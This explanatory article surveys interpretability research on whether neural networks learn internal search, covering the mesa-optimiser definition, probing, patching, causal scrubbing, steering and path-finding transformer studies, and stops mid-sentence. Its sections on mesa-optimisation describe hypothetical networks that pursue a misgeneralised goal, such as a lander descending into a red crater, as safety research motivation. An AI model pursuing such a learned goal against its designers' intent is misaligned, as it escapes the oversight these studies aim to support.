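# Reverse-engineering learned search and optimisation in neural networks

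## What it means for a network to search or optimise

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often millions or billions. Training sets these numbers automatically, and the finished network may do its job very well while the people who trained it have little idea what procedure it follows. Reverse-engineering a network means recovering that procedure from the numbers.

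Some networks do well at board games, mazes and logic puzzles, tasks where people and conventional programs work through possibilities before they answer. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a network with a search routine written by programmers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) left out the routine and ran the network once per position. It still played at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network may have learned to work through future moves internally, or it may only have stored an enormous number of chess patterns, and the strength of its play is not enough to determine which.

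### Networks, layers and passes

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) compares training a network to fitting a curve through data points. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three per pixel, and the task is to find a function that turns them into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. The function has a fixed general form and many free parameters. Most of these are *weights*, which set how strongly one quantity inside the network influences the next. A *loss function* measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of training examples. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the changes, and repeats. In its plain form, the loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks that give the same answers have the same loss even if they work differently inside.

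Most networks consist of *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are called its *activations*. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A *forward pass* is one run from input to output with the weights fixed.

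The transformer, the design behind current language models, works on a sequence of *tokens*. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one. In the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied, each token is one of the 64 squares of the board. The network keeps a vector at each token position, called the *residual stream* (768 numbers per square in Leela), and every layer adds its results to it. *Attention heads* move information between positions. A head computes a score for each pair of positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one for each receiving position, and uses them to combine the information it moves there. The rest of the layer processes each position separately. Leela has 15 layers with 24 heads in each.

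Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, and a forward pass goes through the layers once. A *recurrent* network applies the same layers repeatedly, carrying activations over from one round to the next. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. It runs through its three layers three times before each move, so nine layer applications use only three sets of weights. Many search procedures repeat the same step. A recurrent network can learn that step once, whereas a transformer has to learn it separately in every layer that needs it and can repeat it only as many times as its layers allow.

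### Three ways to the same move

*Search* means generating candidate actions or solutions, assessing them by a criterion and choosing among them. *Look-ahead* means using representations of future moves to choose the present one. It is weaker than search because it requires only a single line of play. A *plan* is an internal representation of future actions that influences the present action. A *heuristic* is a rule that maps features of the present input to an output without working through consequences.

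Researchers define these terms differently. Jenner and colleagues use only the term "look-ahead" because they examined one line of play per position and did not test whether Leela compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that Leela's computation does involve several lines. Bush and colleagues say an agent is planning only if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences. A language model can also search in its written output, where anybody can read it, for example by listing ten options and picking one. Any search within a forward pass is harder to identify.

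A small game makes the difference concrete. In this tic-tac-toe position X is to move:

| X | · | O |
|---|---|---|
| · | O | · |
| · | · | X |

The right move is the bottom-left corner. A look-up table gives it immediately if this board and its answer are stored there. Two heuristics also give it: complete a line if you can, and otherwise block your opponent's. X can't complete a line and O threatens the diagonal, so X blocks. A tree search instead tries all five free squares. After four of them, O takes the bottom-left corner and wins. After the fifth, X holds three corners and threatens to complete both the left column and the bottom row. O can block only one of them, so X wins.

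Someone who sees only the move cannot tell which procedure produced it. "X blocked the diagonal" describes the behaviour, but to explain the mechanism we must also say whether X looked up a stored entry, applied a rule about threats or compared five possible futures.

The table, the rules and the search can give different results on other boards. If this board is rotated by ninety degrees, the rules and the search still work, but a table that lacks the rotated position has no answer. The rules and the search can also differ one move earlier, when X has two opposite corners, O has the centre and it is O's turn. Suppose that when O has nothing to complete or block, its rules are to take the centre, or a corner if the centre is taken, as beginners' rules often are. O then takes a corner, which is the mistake that led to the lost position above. A full search finds that both free corners lose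 and that any side square draws.

Search can also fail, either because it stops too early or because its internal model of the rules is wrong. A search that stops after three moves finds no forced loss in the corner either, because X completes a line only on the fourth. But search keeps the scoring rule separate from the rest of the program. If the game changed so that three in a row lost, a search program would need only a new rule for scoring finished games, whereas the table and the heuristics would need rebuilding. This separation is why some researchers hope to find a network's search and redirect it.

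Tic-tac-toe has fewer than six thousand legal positions, so it is easy to build a complete table of moves that plays exactly as a search would on every board. Chess has far too many positions for such a table, so a chess network has to generalise, and how it generalises determines where it makes mistakes.

### The 2019 definition

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, turned this into a question for AI safety. They call a system an optimiser if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". The space may contain outputs, plans, strategies or anything similar. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights, and they call it the *base optimiser*. If the network it produces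 is also an optimiser, they call that network a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and its objective the *mesa-objective*.

The definition concerns only a system's internal structure. A bottle cap does not meet it, because nothing inside the cap runs a search, even though its designer optimised it to keep water in a bottle.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger used a maze example to explain the emphasis on internal structure. Suppose a network is trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then placed in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It may get lost, go to the exit, or navigate expertly to the arrow. In the last case, its skill has carried over to the new mazes but the intended goal has not. Going to the exit and going to the arrow are the same behaviour in the training mazes, so watching the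 network there cannot reveal which it has learned. Similarly, an internal optimiser and a collection of heuristics can match on every training example and still generalise differently, which gave people who wanted to predict a network's behaviour in new settings a reason to examine its internals.

Hubinger and colleagues also argued that training might well produce search, at least in varied environments. Suppose an environment has *N* kinds of situation, each of which calls for a policy of its own. Training has *P* bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit is the power to halve a set of options. Producing a network that can do *x* bits of searching for itself costs *f(x)* of them. The rest goes into tuned heuristics and has to stretch over all *N* situations, while the search can bring its full *x* bits to whichever situation turns up. Training then favours the *x* that maximises

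$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

An extra bit of search is worthwhile as long as producing it takes fewer than *N* bits of training, where *N* is the number of kinds of situation the network faces. Heuristics therefore work better when there are few kinds of situation, and search works better when there are very many. The paper rightly describes this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, since real situations overlap and a heuristic tuned for one often helps in another.

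They also argued that a network that merely stores an answer for each input can never be a mesa-optimiser, that memory and recurrence make one more likely by giving the computation more time, and that pressure towards fast answers makes one less likely. The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* is sceptical that training favours search, arguing that shortcuts usually need less computation and that the simplicity of a search procedure does not make up the difference. It makes an exception for domains such as randomised mazes, which have few regularities to exploit and so no shortcuts to learn.

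In 2019 nobody had a clear example of a mesa-optimiser. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) presents one, a Sokoban network with an internal planning process and a learned value function, and concludes that mesa-optimisers which act as agents exist. Whether a reader accepts this conclusion depends partly on the evidence and partly on the definition of a mesa-optimiser, which people have disputed since it appeared.

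### What counts as search

An image classifier starts from a vast range of possible pictures, including noise and irrelevant detail, and narrows it layer by layer to one label. Picking one label out of 1,024 is ten bits of narrowing. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) use this example to show that convergence on a small target cannot be what people mean by internal optimisation, since hardly anyone worries about classifiers as optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues had also generally excluded classifiers, because they run no search, but this leaves open what counts as search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, points out that an attention layer scans many inputs and reweights them, which already counts as search on a generous reading. Every transformer would then be a mesa-optimiser, making the term uninformative.

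Read strictly, the 2019 definition covers only selection, one of two kinds of optimisation that Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes. A *selection* process can try many options and gets a score for each. A *control* process gets only one path through the world and has to steer. A heat-seeking missile may carry a simple model of its target's motion and compute a course from a formula, without ever comparing two courses, so the definition excludes it. A chess program combines the two, since it steers through a single game, in which it can't take back a move, by selecting among possible continuations. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* applies the distinction to networks under the names mesa-search and mesa-control.

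A network may not need to search in order to pursue the wrong goal. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* describes a network that has learned to head for the nearest key because keys usually led to reward. It has picked up the wrong goal by applying a simple rule. The essay adds that people seldom weigh more than three or four alternatives, and doubts that they score these against any explicit objective. If so, humans may not fit the definition of a mesa-optimiser, even though they were its prototype. The sequel, *malign generalization without internal search*, imagines a lunar lander trained with landing pads that are always red, whose rules fire its thrusters according to where the red ground lies. If the pad were blue and a nearby crater red, the lander would make a controlled descent into the crater.

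Hubinger granted that simple examples of this kind exist. He doubted that an agent without optimisation could become capable enough to pose a serious risk, but said he was unsure. One reader's reply to the first essay seems more useful for examining real networks. The reader argued that a prisoner who spends an hour a day planning an escape is nearly as great a security risk as one who thinks of nothing else. By the same logic, it matters whether a network searches on some inputs, even if heuristics produce most of its behaviour.

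Textbook search algorithms generate candidates one by one and score each. People rarely search this way. A chess player whose queen is under attack first asks what would deal with the attack, which rules out most legal moves before the player has looked at any of them. NicholasKees and janus suggest that a network could likewise search over constraints, or over compressed descriptions of the board, in which case a researcher looking for a list of candidate moves will find none.

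*Clarifying mesa-optimization* expects learned search to be messier still. It compares a trained network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation. Among its testable predictions is one about the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Programmers often solve this by filling in a table of best values for smaller limits, and the essay predicts that trained networks will not do anything like this. It also predicts that a language model will use different internal mechanisms for chess and Go, although one search algorithm could work for both.

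These predictions rest on the argument that a network with *n* layers might manage only *n* steps of a clean algorithm, too few to be worth the space. A commenter replied that, given more layers than the weight limit, a network could well learn the table method. Fixed depth does limit what a transformer can search in one pass, but not necessarily to one step per layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a theoretical construction for depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. With *k* layers, it looks ahead 1 + 2<sup>*k*−3</sup> steps, which is 5 steps for five layers and 17 for seven.

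### Whether to look at all

There is a reasonable case for giving up on defining search, because the procedures that count as search differ so much. One generates random options and prunes most of them, gradient descent repeatedly alters a single candidate, and binary search halves the space until one option remains, without ever listing candidates. A definition wide enough to cover all three says little more than that a process starts with some options, repeatedly turns them into other options and ends with an action, which is too vague to test for in a network. A narrow definition can be tested, but a negative result rules out only one kind of search. Finding search may also be less useful than people hoped, because many procedures that count as search contain no single, stable objective for a researcher to read off or replace.

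The objection is a good one against looking for "the search module", but it has much less force against looking for pieces of a search process. Scoring an option, comparing two options, and discarding or modifying one are all more tightly defined than search as a whole, and finding any of them inside a network would be evidence about how the rest works. Showing convincingly that a network runs on heuristics instead would also be useful, because we could then expect it to fail where those heuristics fail.

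Giving up would also leave behaviour as the only evidence, and behaviour can mislead. A network can find good moves through heuristics, and it can play bad ones even when its look-ahead works. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that Leela plays bad moves in certain chess puzzles because something else in the network overrides its working look-ahead. NicholasKees and janus say they are confused about what search is, but still recommend studying it if researchers break the vague question into specific ones. Researchers can ask whether the network represents future actions, whether it holds more than one option at a time, whether anything in it scores those options, and whether altering those representations changes the output to match.

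## How researchers test a claim about an internal algorithm

A claim that a network plans can be wrong in several ways. The supposed plan may be an artifact of the researcher's tools, it may exist but have no effect on the network's action, or it may affect the action but represent something other than a plan. Methods differ in which of these errors they can rule out, and the ones that are easiest to apply rule out the fewest.

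An invented network, small enough to understand completely, makes the differences easier to see. A robot has to cross two rooms, each with a single exit on the left or the right. In every training example, a lamp hangs over the exit. The network receives two numbers. The first, $x_1$, is +1 if the lamp in the robot's present room is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and $x_2$ gives the same information about the next room. The network copies these into two activations, $A = x_1$ and $B = x_2$, and computes

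$$\text{log-odds of going right} = 4A + 0B.$$

Log-odds express a probability, and a positive value means "more likely than not". The robot takes the likelier direction, so it always finds the exit. After each move, the network runs again from the new room. $B$ never affects anything.

### Linear probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, saves an activation vector $h$ from each run and labels it with the quantity of interest, such as the square a chess piece will move to two turns later. The network's weights stay fixed while the researcher fits a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ so that

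$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

gives the right label a high probability. (Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one.) The result is an accuracy on inputs that the probe has not met before. Researchers usually keep probes linear, as here, because a more powerful classifier could work out the answer for itself.

A probe can be highly accurate even when the network doesn't use the information it detects. In the robot's network, a probe on $B$ predicts the second move perfectly before the robot has made its first. This does not show that the network is planning, because $B$ has no influence on the first move, and before the second move the network runs again and takes the lamp's position from $A$.

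Real networks also carry information they don't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. Probes could still tell past from present about 80% of the time (guessing would give 50%), roughly as well as on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a related test, probe accuracy on one network fell from 82% to 61% when the network started from random vectors instead.

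A probe can also succeed without relying on the network's computation. To check for this, Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes on the raw Sokoban board and compared them with probes on the network's activations. The probe on $B$ fails this check, since a probe on $x_2$ is just as accurate. Another baseline is an untrained network of the same design, because even random layers can rearrange the input into a form that is easier to read. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a further control, *selectivity*, which is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. If the control task has arbitrary labels, a probe that scores well on both tasks may have memorised the labels.

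Comparing probe results across layers can show where a network computes something. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) gave a transformer a tree as a list of connections between nodes. Before the first layer, a probe at the second node of each connection could hardly recover the connected pair (it scored 0.11 out of 1). After that layer it scored 1.00, so the layer had combined information about both nodes at the second node's position.

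Even a probe that passes all these checks may be reading something that merely correlates with the quantity of interest. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies networks that control robots, distinguishes two standards. A quantity has *weak decodability* if a probe for it works on new inputs of the same kind. It has *strong decodability* if the probe still works, without retraining, after the experimenter changes the input factors on which the quantity depends. A probe that reads the exit's position from $A$ passes the weak test but fails the strong one when the experimenter moves an exit without moving the lamp.

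### The logit lens

A probe needs labels, so it can only find what the researcher thought to look for. The *logit lens* needs none, because it reuses the network's own output head, the part that turns the last layer's activations into a score for every possible token or move. These scores are called *logits*. The researcher takes the activation $h_\ell$ from an intermediate layer $\ell$, skips all the remaining layers and computes

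$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\operatorname{LayerNorm}(h_\ell),$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and LayerNorm a standard rescaling step. What comes out is the prediction the network would have made if the later layers had added nothing to the residual stream. Repeating this at every layer shows, for example, when the final answer first reaches the top of the list.

Reading the resulting sequence as a train of thought can be misleading, because earlier layers need not store information in the format that the output head expects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured some words. Its average predictions differed from the final layer's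 by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the final outputs of a small and a large model from another family differed by 0.0068 bits.

Their *tuned lens* corrects for the format by first transforming $h_\ell$ with a matrix and an offset, which they fit separately for each layer to match the network's final output. This gives much better predictions but pulls every layer towards the final answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the tuned lens can hide intermediate steps more than the plain logit lens does.

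Both lenses have a more serious limitation when used to look for plans. Unembedding an activation measures only its direct effect on the output, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). If a chess network represented the opponent's likely reply at layer 6 in a form that only layer 9 uses, the lenses would miss it. The newer *Jacobian lens* approximately accounts for later computation by estimating how a small change at one layer would alter the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over many prompts. Barez and colleagues report that it is uninformative in the earliest and last layers.

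### Activation patching and ablation

To find out whether a network uses an activation, researchers have to change that activation. In *activation patching*, they start with two inputs that differ in one respect, usually called the clean and corrupted inputs. They run the network on one input and save its activations, then run it on the other while replacing a chosen activation with the saved one. They measure the resulting change in the output.

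The parts of a model that patching can find depend on the two inputs being compared. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of a language model that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation picks out the parts that deal with the language. Patching misses any part that behaves the same way on both inputs, however important it is.

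The direction of patching also matters. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the activations they replace were necessary for the behaviour, and putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. If a network needs two components to find a move, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component is enough by itself, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does not break it. A researcher who patches one component at a time in only one direction can therefore miss both components.

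Output probabilities are a poor measure of the change, because the same internal push can move them a lot or hardly at all. Many researchers therefore use the log-odds,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the move in question. If a chess network gives a move 50%, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. Suppose a patch lowers the log-odds by 1. The odds become $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, and the probability becomes $0.37/1.37$, or about 27%. The same fall takes a move from 99% to about 97%, and from 2% to about 0.7%.

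For language models, researchers often measure a patch's effect by the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer, which equals the log-odds when there are only two answers. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most, but warn that it can give a false positive. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the network will lower that answer's logit and seem to help. Researchers can catch this by checking the two logits separately.

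*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. The simplest version sets the component's activation to zero, but the activation may never be zero in normal use, and later layers may depend on its usual level. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs is somewhat better. *Resampling* replaces it with the activation from another, randomly chosen input, which keeps the values realistic but removes their connection to the current input.

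A component can be important even if ablating it has little effect. Some language models have backup heads that take over when another head stops working, and in one study they compensated for about 70% of the loss. Some heads consistently make the output worse, so an account that leaves them out can seem to explain more of the network's performance than it does. Standard controls include ablating the same number of randomly chosen components and checking whether unrelated behaviours also suffer.

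*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of measure and corrupted input can change the conclusion. The checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) therefore recommends repeating an experiment with other measures, corruptions and sets of prompts, after confirming that the corrupted input is realistic and changes the behaviour.

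With these precautions, patching can distinguish information that a network uses from information it merely contains. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read a coming rhyme from the end of the previous line in the largest models of three language-model families, but patching at that point redirected the rhyme in only one of them. In the robot's network, patching $B$ has no effect, but patching $A$ from a run with the lamp on the right into one with the lamp on the left raises the log-odds of going right from −4 to +4, which raises the probability from 1.8% to 98.2%.

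Patching shows that $A$ causes the action, but not what $A$ represents. A researcher who had already found that a probe can read the exit's position from $A$ might label it "exit" and take the patching result as confirmation. But $A$ actually holds the position of the lamp, so if somebody hangs the lamp on the opposite wall, the robot walks into that wall. Testing the label requires inputs for which the competing labels imply different behaviour.

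### Causal scrubbing

A full account of an algorithm describes what many components do, and testing them one at a time can miss errors in how they fit together. Redwood Research's 2022 method, *Causal Scrubbing*, tests the whole account. The researcher first writes down which component computes which quantity. A program then replaces each component's activation with one from another input on which, according to the account, that quantity has the same value. If a component is irrelevant under the account, the program uses its activation from a random input. If the account is right, these replacements should not hurt performance.

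Suppose researchers claim that a network takes three numbers and checks whether either of the first two exceeds 3, using one component for each check. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), the program may replace the first component's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. The program makes many such replacements in the same run.

Brinkmann and colleagues give the score as

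$$\text{recovered loss} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact network, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss of a network that gives every answer the same score. If these are 0.2, 0.6 and 2.2, the account recovers 80% of the performance. This percentage can fall below zero or exceed 100%, and it depends on the baseline, for which Redwood Research used shuffled labels instead of uniform guesses.

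Popular explanations have scored poorly under this method. One concerned *induction*, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when "A" reappears. Redwood Research found that the simple version of the standard account recovered only 35% of a small model's performance. Adding more routes for the information raised this to 86%. For a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, a broad account recovered 88%, but a more detailed one recovered only 72%. A more detailed account permits more replacements, so it can fail in more ways.

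A high score doesn't prove that an account is correct. Two features that always occur together allow exactly the same replacements, so if every lamp hangs over an exit, the wrong label on $A$ would still score 100%. An account can also score too high if it leaves out a component that harms performance.

One of the method's developers later commented that few researchers had adopted it, partly because it makes explanations look bad. The developer said they look bad "because they actually are unimpressive", and had come to doubt that anybody could faithfully explain networks beyond toy size. A commenter replied that the published explanation of a small network for modular addition had held up quite well. Both can be right, and most of the networks that researchers have explained most fully are small.

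### Transcoders and feature graphs

Patching and scrubbing require a choice of components, and the obvious ones are often poor units. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A *transcoder* is a substitute for one of the network's position-by-position layers, built from units that are easier to interpret. It learns from examples of the layer's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$. In the version that Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) use in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, it computes

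$$z = \operatorname{Top\text{-}K}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D z + b_D.$$

The vector $z$ has one entry for each of many *features*, but Top-K sets all except the $K$ largest entries to zero. Each remaining feature adds its own fixed direction, a column of $W_D$, to the approximate output $\hat{y}$. Because only a few features are active at once, people can look at the inputs that activate one and try to name it. Three chess players rated how consistent these inputs were, giving transcoder features an average of 4.15 out of 5 and the original neurons 2.05.

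Researchers can then connect the features active on a particular input into a graph. One way to calculate the strength of a connection from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$z_s \, (v^{\text{in}}_t)^{\top} J \, v^{\text{out}}_s.$$

Here $z_s$ is the activation of $s$, $v^{\text{out}}_s$ is the direction $s$ writes, $v^{\text{in}}_t$ is the direction $t$ responds to, and $J$ is a matrix that describes how a small change at the position of $s$ carries through to the position of $t$. Some transcoders write to several later layers, in which case the contributions add up. Lin and colleagues instead intervene on one feature and measure how the later features and the probability of the move change.

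The finished graph describes the substitute, which only approximates the network. One common way of building these graphs also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph cannot explain why the network moved information from one square or word to another. Each graph covers a single input, and researchers have to prune it heavily before anyone can read it. The names of the features are guesses, and Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave the same direction in a language model quite different meanings, depending on which data set supplied the examples.

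Researchers can replace the real layer's output with the transcoder's and measure how much of the original performance remains. They can also test the main connections by intervening in the original network.

### Steering

*Steering* changes an activation in a chosen direction and tests whether the behaviour follows. The researcher needs a vector $v$ that supposedly represents something, and a strength $\alpha$, and replaces $h$ with

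$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v.$$

The vector may come from a probe, from a transcoder feature, or from the difference between average activations on two kinds of input. If $v$ is a feature's current contribution, setting $\alpha = -1$ removes it, so ablation is a special case.

If a network plays worse after researchers disable a suspected planning mechanism, that is weak evidence that the mechanism plans, because disabling almost any part of a network usually makes it play worse. Steering is a more demanding test. If a direction represents "the route goes through this square", adding it to the network's activations should send the agent through that square, and adding the directions for other squares should send it elsewhere. A random direction is very unlikely to produce that pattern.

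Unlike patching, steering can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Setting $A$ to 3 gives the robot log-odds of 12, although no arrangement of lamps gives more than 4. In a larger network, steering too strongly may trigger the behaviour by a route the network doesn't normally use, or may damage the network. Researchers therefore try a range of strengths, compare the results with those from random directions of the same size, and look for side effects. Even with these checks, a success shows that the direction can control the behaviour but doesn't establish whether it normally does.

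### Reading the weights

The results of all these experiments depend on the inputs the researcher chose. The weights determine what the network does on every input, so an algorithm read directly from them can support the strongest claim. In the robot's network, the coefficient of $B$ is zero, so $B$ is unused. Tracing $A$ back to its source shows that it comes from the lamp, which means its label was wrong even though it passed the patching and scrubbing tests.

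The best-known success is the small transformer for modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. Sharkey and colleagues describe how the network used a method nobody had expected, based on Fourier transforms. It represents numbers using waves of a few frequencies, which amounts to placing them around circles, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles and sums wrap around automatically. Researchers tested this by removing those frequencies, which greatly increased the loss. Removing other frequencies chosen at random had no effect.

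An even harder test is to build a replacement by hand. In a network that recognises images, researchers replaced the parts that detect curves with simple versions written from their own explanation. Researchers can also compile a known program into a network's weights and check whether an interpretability method recovers it.

Researchers who find an algorithm by reading some of a network's weights may wrongly assume that it accounts for the behaviour. The rest of the network may override the algorithm or produce most of the behaviour, so they still need to test the explanation with ablation or scrubbing. Reading weights also becomes much harder as networks grow, and it has so far succeeded only on small networks and single parts of larger ones.

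### Three questions for every case

Few studies use all of these methods, and researchers often describe quite different findings with the same word, "planning". Three questions keep the findings apart:

1. Does the network represent a plan?
2. Does that representation cause the action?
3. Do we know the process that builds it?

Probes with good controls can test whether a network represents a plan, and patching or steering can test whether it uses that plan. Testing whether the network found the plan by searching usually requires scrubbing, feature graphs or a reading of the weights. A network might store a three-move plan and follow it faithfully, but have recognised the whole plan from a familiar pattern without comparing it with any alternatives.

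## Small transformers that find paths in trees and graphs

Path-finding suits this kind of work because a program can generate endless random graphs and check every answer, and the networks that learn the task are small enough for researchers to follow the computation from layer to layer. In 2024, two groups did this with transformers trained to find paths. Both found that the network assembles a route internally before it outputs the first step, but the two networks use different algorithms, and one needs far fewer layers than the other.

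### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt describes a *tree*, a structure in which every node except the root has exactly one parent. The trees have 16 nodes, and no node has more than two children. The prompt lists the 15 parent–child connections, or *edges*, in random order, then names the goal, which is always a *leaf* (a node without children), and the root. The transformer has to output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time.

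The network trained on 150,000 of the more than 10<sup>17</sup> possible trees of this kind. It got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees, so it cannot have memorised its answers.

The hard part is choosing between branches. If the root has two children, nothing about either child shows which one leads to the goal, and the network has to choose within one forward pass, without writing out intermediate steps. Starting from the goal is much easier because each node has only one parent, so there is only one path back to the root.

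The network works backwards from the goal. For example, a small tree might have the edges R→A, R→B, A→C, B→D and D→G, where R is the root and G is the goal. In the first layer, the attention head copies the parent in each edge to the position of the child, so the position of D in "B→D" holds both B and D. The same head copies the goal to the last position in the prompt, where the network makes its prediction. In the second layer, the head finds the edge whose child is G and copies its parent, D, to the last position. The third layer does the same for D and adds B, and the fourth adds R. The last position now holds the chain G, D, B, R, and the right move is B, the node next to the root.

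This is *backward chaining*. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that perform it *deduction heads*. They do the reverse of induction heads. Given an earlier "A B" and a present "B", they retrieve "A".

Several experiments support this account. The edge probe from the previous section became perfect at the child's position after the first layer but reached only 0.19 at the parent's. This is expected because tokens in this network can't attend to later ones, and the child comes after its parent in the prompt. A probe for the goal at the positions of the path rose from 0.03 to 1.00 over the same layer.

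The researchers tested the climb with causal scrubbing. If the account is right, the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node that is $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal, and nothing else about the tree affects what it writes. They therefore replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at that height. The network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. This is the expected limit, because the first layer joins edges and each of the other five layers can climb one.

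The researchers could also read the second layer's matching rule from the weights. The computation between the heads made this intractable in later layers, so the account of those layers depends on the scrubbing.

On short paths, the network represents future moves, uses them to choose the current one, and builds them by a process that we can describe step by step. This is look-ahead, and the chain of nodes is a plan, but it is hardly search because the network never compares two routes. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* points out that any tree contains at most one path between two nodes, which removes most of the need to search.

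### Paths longer than five edges

The network is often right even about paths with many more than five edges, partly because it also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It does this at *register tokens*, Brinkmann and colleagues' term for positions that hold nothing useful, such as commas, or whose contents the network has already copied elsewhere. In the first layer, each register copies a node from the edge list, and in the next few layers it climbs from there. The last layers can then join these fragments to the main chain. If the main chain runs from G up to B and a register holds a fragment from B up to A, copying the fragment extends the chain to A in one step.

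The registers come before the goal in the prompt, and each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the registers' starting points cannot depend on the goal. Whether a fragment is useful is therefore partly luck. The starting points depend mostly on the registers' positions. For example, the register at position 36 usually starts from node 6, but not if node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list.

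A probe on the registers after the fourth layer recovered these fragments with a score of 0.93. The researchers had worked out the expected fragments from the network's attention patterns, so the probe confirms only that the registers hold what the head seems to copy there. They then patched the registers with activations from other trees. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little at five, and a clear effect on longer paths, which is consistent with a main climb that covers at most five edges. But the registers did not account for all of the network's success on long paths.

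The rest comes at least partly from a heuristic. The network favours children of the current node that have children of their own, because a leaf is a dead end unless it is the goal. The heads in the last two layers attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent. For most nodes the two effects roughly cancel, but leaves are never parents, so their scores are only lowered. The current node's children avoid this reduction, and those with children of their own also have their scores raised. Nodes already on the path also lower their own scores.

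Probes for the current node's children scored 0.00 after the fourth layer, 0.48 after the fifth and 0.98 after the sixth, which places this step in the last two layers. The rule works best on long paths because they use up most of the 16 nodes and leave few for side branches, so a wrong turn often leads to a single leaf.

The simple account fails in the same two layers. On paths of more than five edges, scrubbing still works for the first four layers, but the network makes confident mistakes when the researchers scrub the last two heads as if they were only climbing. Most of its performance returns if the program leaves alone what these two heads read from the edges and registers. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the program doesn't test the contributions it leaves alone.

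The network trained on shuffled edge lists, but Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that list the edges in order from the leaves up to the root. In preliminary checks on other orders, they saw similar mechanisms with different registers.

### Sets of reachable vertices

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a harder problem. The graphs have one-way edges and no loops, and a node can have several parents, so working backwards from the goal can also lead to dead ends. Given the edges, a start and a goal, the network has to output a node that comes next on some path to the goal.

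The measure of difficulty is *lookahead*, the number of steps the network must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. It equals the length of the right path or of the longest separate path from the start, whichever is shorter. If the goal is twenty steps away but every wrong branch ends after two, the lookahead is two, because the network can identify the right branch by ruling out the others.

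To find the algorithm, they extracted a computation graph for each input, in these steps:

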